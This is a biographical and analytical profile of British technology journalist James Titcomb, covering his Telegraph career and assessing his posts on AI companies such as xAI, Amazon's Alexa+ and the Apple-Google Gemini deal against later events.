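# James Titcomb: career, technology reporting and public comments on AI

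## From City A.M. to technology editor of The Telegraph

James Titcomb is a British journalist who has twice been technology editor of The Telegraph, a British national newspaper. A technology editor directs a newspaper's technology coverage and usually writes some of it. Between his two stints in that job, Titcomb ran the paper's Silicon Valley bureau in San Francisco, where he managed a handful of reporters and covered a beat of his own.

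Little has been published about Titcomb's career. Nearly all the information about the early part comes from six sentences by Roush (2021), in *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor*, a notice on Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. (The "Telegram" in the headline is a mistake for The Telegraph.) Roush wrote it when Titcomb was about to become technology editor for the second time, and listed the earlier jobs with the most recent first. The notice gives a start date for only one of those jobs and a length for only one other, so it establishes the order of the jobs but almost none of their dates.

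### Reporter first, then editor

Titcomb has a master's degree from City University London. Roush doesn't give the subject or year, but journalism is the obvious guess because City has a well-known journalism school.

The earliest job on Roush's list is reporter at City A.M., a London newspaper for business and finance workers. City A.M., founded in 2005, says it distributes copies at more than 400 commuter hubs and over 500 offices, mostly in the City of London and the capital's other business districts.

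Titcomb moved from City A.M. to The Telegraph and spent two years there as a business reporter. The Telegraph is a general daily with a Sunday sister title, The Sunday Telegraph, and business is one of its many departments. The work probably changed less than the employer did, since a business reporter on either paper finds, checks and writes stories about companies, while someone else decides which ones matter that day.

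Titcomb's next post was technology news editor. On British papers, news editors typically assign the day's stories, chase the reporters writing them and read the copy when it comes in. A technology editor generally ranks above the news editor and is responsible for the coverage as a whole, including longer-term decisions about which companies and subjects to cover. There is no record of how The Telegraph divided the two jobs before 2018 or how many reporters Titcomb directed.

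Titcomb was technology editor of The Telegraph by March 2018, when the paper announced his next move. By then he had spent two years as a business reporter and an unknown length of time in the two technology posts. If he held these jobs one after another, he must have joined the paper by about early 2016, and possibly years earlier.

### Technology Intelligence

Titcomb's next move came out of a commercial decision by The Telegraph, which launched a technology desk called Technology Intelligence in March 2018. Nick Hugh, chief executive of the paper's publisher, Telegraph Media Group, announced it at Advertising Week Europe, a trade conference in London. BusinessCloud's *The Telegraph launches Technology Intelligence venture* (2018) and Roush's *The Telegraph launches tech section that includes U.S. reporters* (2018) are both dated 19 March.

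The Telegraph's stated aim was to become "the leading UK publisher of technology journalism", Tobitt reported in *The Telegraph aims to become UK’s ‘leading publisher of technology journalism’* for the trade title Press Gazette. Allister Heath, editor of The Sunday Telegraph, led the project. He argued that technology journalism had once been about devices but now touched everything, so a paper that treated it as a specialist subject was missing the main story.

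The Telegraph also planned to make money from the new coverage. It put most of it behind a metered paywall, so people had to at least register to read much of it. Digiday, a media and marketing trade publication, reported that the paper was aiming for 3 million registered users by the end of 2018 and 10 million eventually. Besides articles, the technology desk produced a daily page in the business section, newsletters, a weekly podcast, short briefings for Amazon's Alexa speakers and material for Snapchat.

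Heath promised that the desk would campaign for policies to help entrepreneurs as well as cover technology. According to InPublishing's *The Telegraph announces Technology Intelligence*, the newspaper wanted to answer why Britain produces £100 million companies but not £100 billion ones. Harry de Quetteville, the desk's special correspondent and a former comment editor, opened the coverage with a five-part series on where the world's first trillion-dollar company might come from, and why it might be Britain.

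Digiday adds that regulating and taxing technology companies was to be a key topic. The launch was well timed because it coincided with the row over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a data breach affecting 50 million Facebook profiles. Heath shared the conference stage with a British minister, Margot James, who wanted regulation that would not stifle growth. Support for British start-ups is easily combined with distrust of American giants, but this was the editors' line and doesn't show what Titcomb personally thought about either.

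In early 2018, just before Titcomb left for California, AI had a modest place in the paper's technology coverage. The paper divided that coverage into five themes: companies, devices, development, the political and social effects of technology, and British start-ups. It listed AI under development, alongside virtual reality, augmented reality, cyber security, driverless cars and cryptocurrency, which was a reasonable classification at the time.

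### Who worked on the desk

Staff counts differ, mostly because they cover different things at different times. At the launch, Tobitt reported 12 new jobs, with nine journalists in London and five in Silicon Valley, 14 in total. Digiday reported 15 new staff, mostly editorial, across London, Brussels, Silicon Valley, Taipei, Tel Aviv and Washington.

The figure of 12 staff comes from a slightly later round of appointments, which Tobitt covered for Press Gazette in *Telegraph announces six new hires for technology team*. Talking Biz News printed the full list of 12 names. Six came from outside The Telegraph, and the other six, including Titcomb, already worked there. The paper said that several more appointments would follow this first batch.

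The most senior outside hire was Robin Pagnamenta, who had been deputy business editor of The Times. As head of Technology Intelligence, he was to be responsible for all of the paper's technology journalism. Ellie Zolfagharifard joined as news editor from Mail Online, the Daily Mail's website. Although Titcomb's new title included the word "chief", he ran only the American team, while Pagnamenta ran the whole desk from London and Heath had overall charge of the project.

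### Five people in San Francisco

Tobitt's launch report calls the Californian office The Telegraph's biggest-ever foreign bureau. Talking Biz News describes it more narrowly, as the largest new overseas deployment in the paper's modern history. The second wording is safer because the paper could have built up a bigger bureau over decades without ever sending so many people at once. Both descriptions come from the paper's own publicity, and neither source compares the office with earlier bureaus.

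But the office was small. The paper first sent two reporters to San Francisco with Titcomb: Margi Murphy, who already covered technology for the paper, and Laurence Dodds, until then an assistant comment editor. A later staff list from Roxhill Media, which runs a database of journalists for public relations firms, shows these three and two others in American posts. The other two were Matthew Field, whom the paper had first hired as a reporter on the main desk, and Olivia Feld, a senior reporter due to start that November.

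That makes five including Titcomb. Roush wrote in 2021 that Titcomb oversaw five reporters, which would make six. The bureau may have grown by one, or "a team of five" may have been repeated as "five reporters". Either way, with only four or five reporters, the bureau was small enough that its chief had to report too.

Roxhill lists a company or field for most of the American staff: Amazon for Titcomb, Google for Murphy, Netflix for Dodds and consumer technology for Field. Joseph Archer, a reporter who had come from The Sun, covered AI along with robotics and medical technology. By that list, Titcomb, the Silicon Valley bureau chief in 2018, was not the newspaper's AI correspondent, although anyone who covers Amazon will come across the subject.

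Roush says the job started in August 2018, about five months after the announcement. In March, Tobitt understood that the paper wanted the full team running within a month, so either recruitment ran late or the move to California took longer than the hiring.

Roxhill also recorded that the paper's technology team held a news conference at 8:30am each day, the heads of all the desks met at 11:30am, and there was another conference at 4pm. The Sunday Telegraph held separate features meetings on Tuesdays and news meetings on Thursdays and Fridays. These are presumably London times. San Francisco is normally eight hours behind, so the first daily meeting fell at 12:30am there and the last at 8am. A bureau chief there starts work as editors in London are settling the next day's paper, and has to secure space for American stories during a short overlap or by message overnight.

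The time difference helped with the desk's daily newsletter, which rounded up the day's technology stories and previewed the next day's. The American team produced it, since they were still working when London went home. The job was a promotion for Titcomb, and the paper described it as one. It was also narrower than his previous job, because he ran one office instead of a national paper's whole technology coverage. But he was closer to a larger story and had reporters who answered directly to him.

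Roxhill compiled its list for a write-up of a panel discussion with Pagnamenta and de Quetteville. The discussion included a prediction that forms of intelligence far beyond the human mind were about to emerge. The prediction could easily be misattributed to Titcomb, who was not on the panel.

### Back to London

On 16 June 2021 Roush reported that Titcomb was returning to London as technology editor, a little under three years after starting in San Francisco. He had held the same title in early 2018, but the job may have been different. Judging by the titles, the technology editor was the paper's senior technology journalist before Technology Intelligence existed, whereas Pagnamenta was the senior technology journalist under the 2018 arrangement. Roush mentions neither Pagnamenta nor Technology Intelligence, so it is unclear whether Titcomb took over the whole desk in 2021 or worked under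 someone else. Either way, he moved from directing a few reporters in one place to a post that usually deals with the coverage as a whole, and by then he had managed people on both sides of the Atlantic.

Titcomb is not among the recent winners on Press Gazette's *Technology Journalism* page, which covers that category of the British Journalism Awards, or among the young journalists MHP Group's *30 to Watch* honoured between 2012 and 2025. Both pages list only winners, so he may have been shortlisted, and he may have won other awards.

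Roush's notice is also the latest dated source for any of Titcomb's posts, so his job title in 2026 is unconfirmed. A few searches for a byline, an author page or an announcement turned up no record of a move to The Times. The technology journalist known to have moved between the two papers is Pagnamenta, who went from The Times to The Telegraph.

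## What Titcomb has covered, and how much of it concerns AI

There is little direct evidence that AI takes up much of Titcomb's time, though it may well do so by now, as it does for many technology journalists. Searches for signed Telegraph articles from before 2018 and from each later stage of his career found none with a confirmed byline, including on OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, British AI policy and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Titcomb has presumably signed hundreds of articles, and plenty of them could be about AI. But without the articles it's impossible to work out what share were about AI, or when that share grew.

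### The Telegraph's technology stories and beats

Other outlets picked up some of The Telegraph's technology stories from 2017, when Titcomb probably already held one of his two technology posts. In April, Anthony Noto, a senior Twitter executive, told the paper that Twitter hoped to stream pay-TV channels on its site and apps. According to Engadget's *Twitter hopes to stream paid TV* (2017), viewers would still have needed a TV subscription, but they could have watched Premier League football and commented on it in one place.

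In October, The Telegraph reported that the song-recognition service Shazam had made only £40.3 million in a year, up from £35.2 million. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Shazam struggles to live up to billon-dollar valution* (2017) compared that with the company's billion-dollar valuation. Both are ordinary business stories, and it is unconfirmed whether Titcomb wrote either, so they are better evidence of what The Telegraph covers than of what he covers.

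Roxhill Media's 2018 staff list gives a company or subject for 11 of the journalists, and Joseph Archer was the only one listed as covering AI. Others covered cyber security, start-ups, legal affairs, video games, cryptocurrency and batteries, and the effects of technology on society.

There is no similar list for the period after Titcomb returned to London in 2021. Even a list might not show how much of his work concerns AI, because a technology editor influences a lot of coverage published under other people's names. The desk could have covered mostly AI while Titcomb himself wrote mostly about something else, or the other way round.

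### Fifteen posts on X

The best evidence for recent years is a third-party archive of Titcomb's posts on X (formerly Twitter), which attaches each post to the news story it comments on. Its page for Titcomb has 15 separate remarks, dated from March 2024 to March 2026.

Four of the 15 are plainly about AI. They cover Apple's talks with Google over the Gemini models, the UK competition regulator's review of AI deals, fundraising by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The other 11 include remarks on X itself, Facebook's owner Meta, the banking app Revolut, the security company CrowdStrike and the software company Autonomy.

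Four of the 15 remarks (27%) concern AI, but that share isn't an estimate of how much of Titcomb's reporting does, because the remarks are about other outlets' stories and the site chose which ones to keep. The figure could be too high, since a site that follows the biggest technology stories would have picked up a lot of AI news in those two years. It could also be too low, since a journalist with something new to report about AI would probably put it in an article rather than in a comment on a competitor's story.

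The sample is also only 15 posts. Even if the site had picked them at random from everything Titcomb wrote on X, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to about half. And the archive page starts in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, so it can't show whether AI *came* to dominate Titcomb's coverage or already did before then.

### Apple's encryption dispute with the British government

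Titcomb has commented on subjects outside AI, including a fight over iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to much of what its customers store there, so it can unlock their backups and photos when the law requires it. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection extends end-to-end encryption to most of this material. Only the customer's devices then have the keys, so Apple can't hand over the protected data in readable form.

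In early 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into data protected like this, including the data of people abroad. It used the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which generally bars a company from revealing that it has received such an order. The Washington Post reported the order on 7 February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users would eventually have to turn it off. iMessage and FaceTime kept their end-to-end encryption, which doesn't depend on the setting.

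Titcomb compared Britain with China. The comparison has an obvious basis, since a Chinese state-backed company has run iCloud for users in mainland China since 2018, and critics have long worried about the government's access to their data. But the legal position is different in Britain, where a minister needs approval from a current or former senior judge before issuing an order of this kind, and a company can challenge it before a tribunal, as Apple did. Titcomb's post was too short to explain that distinction, and it would be a mistake to read it as his considered view of British surveillance law.

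In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' data, but the setting remained unavailable to British users. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to the data of people in Britain.

### Autonomy

Autonomy was a British software company that the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) agreed to buy in 2011 for about $11 billion. The sale fits a long-standing interest of The Telegraph's technology desk, which, according to Roxhill Media, wanted to know why British technology start-ups "sell out" to bigger American companies. Autonomy could generously be classed as an AI company because its software used statistical methods to find patterns in emails and documents, but the court case was about its accounts.

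HP wrote down the value of Autonomy by $8.8 billion in 2012 and blamed more than $5 billion of that on accounting improprieties. It alleged that Autonomy had exaggerated its growth as a software company, partly by selling hardware at a loss without properly disclosing it and partly through contrived sales to resellers. Mike Lynch, Autonomy's founder, denied wrongdoing and blamed HP's management for the failure.

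In January 2022 the High Court in London found largely in HP's favour in a civil case against Lynch and Sushovan Hussain, Autonomy's former finance chief. In June 2024 a jury in San Francisco acquitted Lynch of criminal fraud. The different results can be reconciled because the English judge had to decide only what was more likely than not, while the American jury needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lynch died two months after the acquittal, when his yacht sank off Sicily.

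In July 2025 the High Court ruled that HP had lost more than £700 million, far below the roughly $5 billion it had originally claimed. The main part of the calculation compared the price HP paid with what it would have paid if it had known Autonomy's true position. The judge thought HP would still have bought the company, but for somewhat less.

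## Titcomb's comments on AI companies, and what happened next

In May 2024 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, little more than a year old, announced that it had raised $6 billion. Titcomb predicted on X that people would look back with "utter bemusement" at companies raising billions for the same Nvidia chips and building large language models (LLMs) that most people can't tell apart. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train LLMs, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The remark appears in the third-party archive of his posts, but searches did not find the original.

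Titcomb made one claim about products and another about money. They are connected, because customers who see no difference between two products tend to buy the cheaper one, and then neither seller earns much. But the second claim could be wrong even if the first is right.

### Can people tell the models apart?

The best evidence on what users notice comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put the gap between the top model and the tenth at 5.4% of the rating, down from 11.9% a year earlier, and the gap between the top two at 0.7%. By the usual chess formula, even these users, who had gone to the site specifically to compare models, would prefer the best model to the tenth-best about 60 times in 100, and to the runner-up about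 51 times.

Harder questions already separated the models much more clearly when Titcomb was writing. xAI reported that its Grok-1.5 model scored 36% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. On MMLU, an easier and broader exam, the scores were closer, with Grok-1.5 at 81% and GPT-4o at 89%.

The same pattern holds in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, and the best five all scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Models have more room to differ on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. The top score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, for its own Claude Fable 5.2.

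NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) described a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting in the US midterms. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, though the nonprofit that ran it reported similar results on the ordinary website. Someone who asks one chatbot for a registration deadline and gets a confident but wrong answer has no reason to suspect that another would have got it right.

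People do notice a chatbot's personality. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Grok became distinctive for a worse reason in July 2025, when it praised Hitler on X. xAI later apologised.

Titcomb's claim about "most people" was about right for everyday questions. His description of the chips was less accurate. Google trained its Gemini models on processors it designed, and Anthropic has used chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia. His description fitted xAI very well, since the company's first big data centre, in Memphis, opened with 100,000 Nvidia processors.

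### Was the money well spent?

xAI's investors did very well on paper. The May 2024 round valued the company at $24 billion. xAI merged with X in March 2025, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in a share deal that valued it at $250 billion. The early investors gained less than tenfold because later rounds diluted their stakes and part of the $250 billion was for X. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid.

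Bloomberg reported that xAI lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million. In August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (2026), Musk told staff at the coding-tool company Cursor that SpaceX had to catch up with its AI rivals, and also warned that AI could not be controlled. If Musk thought SpaceX was behind, he evidently didn't think the leading models were interchangeable.

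The spending is easier to justify at other AI companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Much of that came from businesses, and especially from programmers, who use models for work where the differences between them are noticeable. The main weakness in Titcomb's argument is that an AI company can make a lot of money even if most people can't tell its model from a competitor's, as long as its highest-paying customers can. However, these companies were also spending enormous sums on computing, so high revenue didn't necessarily mean profit.

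A second defence of the spending is that it could be useful even if the investors lose their money. Jeff Boudier of the AI platform Hugging Face, quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *A bubble which is about to burst*, took comfort from the telecoms companies that overspent in the 1990s and left behind the infrastructure for the internet. The analogy is weaker for chips than for buildings and power lines, because fibre-optic cable laid in 1999 was still useful decades later, but an AI processor can be outclassed in a few years. A benefit to later companies also does little for whoever paid for the chips, so Boudier could be right and Titcomb's bemusement still justified.

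Titcomb expressed these doubts early, and many others later shared them. In August 2025 Matthew Field, who had worked for him in San Francisco, linked a sell-off in AI shares to a study warning that most investments in AI were earning nothing. His Telegraph article, *The warning signs the AI bubble is about to burst* (Field, 2025), also recalled a Barron's cover story of March 2000 on when the internet bubble would burst. That October Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, described how technology investors distinguish a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves useful things behind, from a "bad" financial one. He thought the AI boom was probably both. The Bank of England and other institutions were already warning that share prices had risen too far.

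The prices did fall a year later. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index full of technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November 2026, which left it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. But the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December, Xinhua reported, still more than 40% above its level of about 16,900 when xAI announced its $6 billion. Someone who read Titcomb's post and sold a Nasdaq fund that week would have missed that gain.

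The Bank's warning of November 2026 is more relevant to Titcomb's point because it was about how companies pay for computing. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chip company invests in a customer, which spends the money on that company's chips. The chip company then reports higher sales, although some of the money was its own.

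xAI itself was an example. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported a plan for a separate company to borrow money, buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI, with Nvidia putting in up to $2 billion. If xAI then failed to pay the rent, Nvidia could lose both its investment and a customer, and the lenders would be left with used chips.

These events don't show whether the spending was wise. Titcomb didn't say when the bemusement he predicted would come, so neither a boom nor a bad autumn can settle whether he was right. His prediction looks more accurate for xAI, which spent billions and was still trying to catch up, than for the industry as a whole.

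### Amazon's new Alexa

In October 2024 Titcomb commented on a Bloomberg report about Amazon's attempt to rebuild Alexa around an LLM. He had covered Amazon in San Francisco, so he probably knew the background well. But his post, which opens with "In summary", seems to condense Bloomberg's story rather than give his own verdict on Alexa.

Amazon had demonstrated the new version in September 2023 and still hadn't released it. One difficulty was that the old Alexa did a narrow job reliably. It turned speech into text, matched the text to one of a fixed set of commands, picked out details such as "ten minutes", and passed them to a program that set the timer. An LLM handles unexpected phrasing and follow-up questions much better, but it generates its output piece by piece and can get it wrong. Small errors matter more in Alexa than in a chatbot, because a slightly wrong instruction to a smart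 lock can leave a door unlocked.

Amazon announced the result, Alexa+, in February 2025. It ran on Amazon's own models and Anthropic's, and cost $19.99 a month but was free for Amazon Prime members. It had reached a million users by June 2025, and Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Amazon said people talked to it two or three times as much as to the old version.

The new Alexa was late, but it didn't fail. Demand for it is harder to judge. A million users was a small number compared with the 600 million Alexa devices Amazon said were in use, though access was still limited then. Prime members got it free, so the number of users is weak evidence of whether anyone would pay $19.99 for it. More conversation could mean that people liked the new Alexa or that they had to repeat their requests.

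### Apple, Google and the search deal

Titcomb's most testable comment dates from March 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks to put Google's Gemini models on the iPhone. Titcomb inferred that the two companies expected the US courts to leave their existing search deal alone. Under that deal, Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. It paid $20 billion for 2022, according to court documents. The US Justice Department had sued Google over such deals, and Judge Amit Mehta had heard the evidence but not yet ruled.

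The inference was sensible, because two companies that expected a court to break up one partnership would be taking a risk by negotiating another, especially in a neighbouring market where the government might see the same problem. But talks don't commit either company to a deal, and a contract can include a clause for a bad ruling. The deals also differ in kind, since Google pays Apple for access to its users in the search deal, while Apple would pay Google for technology in a licensing deal. Apple was also keeping its options open, and announced an agreement with OpenAI that June.

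In August 2024 Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through its default deals, so any confidence the companies had about the first ruling was misplaced. His September 2025 decision on remedies was much better for them. He banned exclusive contracts, including for the Gemini app, but let Google keep paying Apple for default placement. He later limited default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

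Mehta was reluctant to intervene more heavily partly because AI chatbots had started to compete with Google's search engine. Titcomb had treated the Gemini talks as a sign that the search deal was safe, and the growth of AI later helped protect it.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Gemini, including those for a more personal Siri. Titcomb was therefore right to take the talks seriously. He was also roughly right that the search deal would survive, although it became less exclusive and easier to challenge. These outcomes don't show whether he was right about what the companies and their lawyers expected in March 2024.

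### Regulation and AI risk

Searches found no signed columns, interviews or panel appearances in which Titcomb discusses AI safety, catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate AI. The closest is a joke from April 2024 about reports on AI by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. The joke depended on an image that is missing from the archive. It is unclear from the surviving text whether he was mocking the number of reports, their contents or something else, or whether he wanted the CMA to do more or less.

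That month the CMA published a long update on the companies that build AI models, in which it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology giants. About two weeks later it asked for comments on three deals: Microsoft's investment in the French company Mistral, Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic. It went on to examine Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

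By March 2025 the CMA had let all five go ahead. It decided that four of them fell outside its merger rules, and that the fifth, Microsoft's hiring from Inflection, did not threaten competition.
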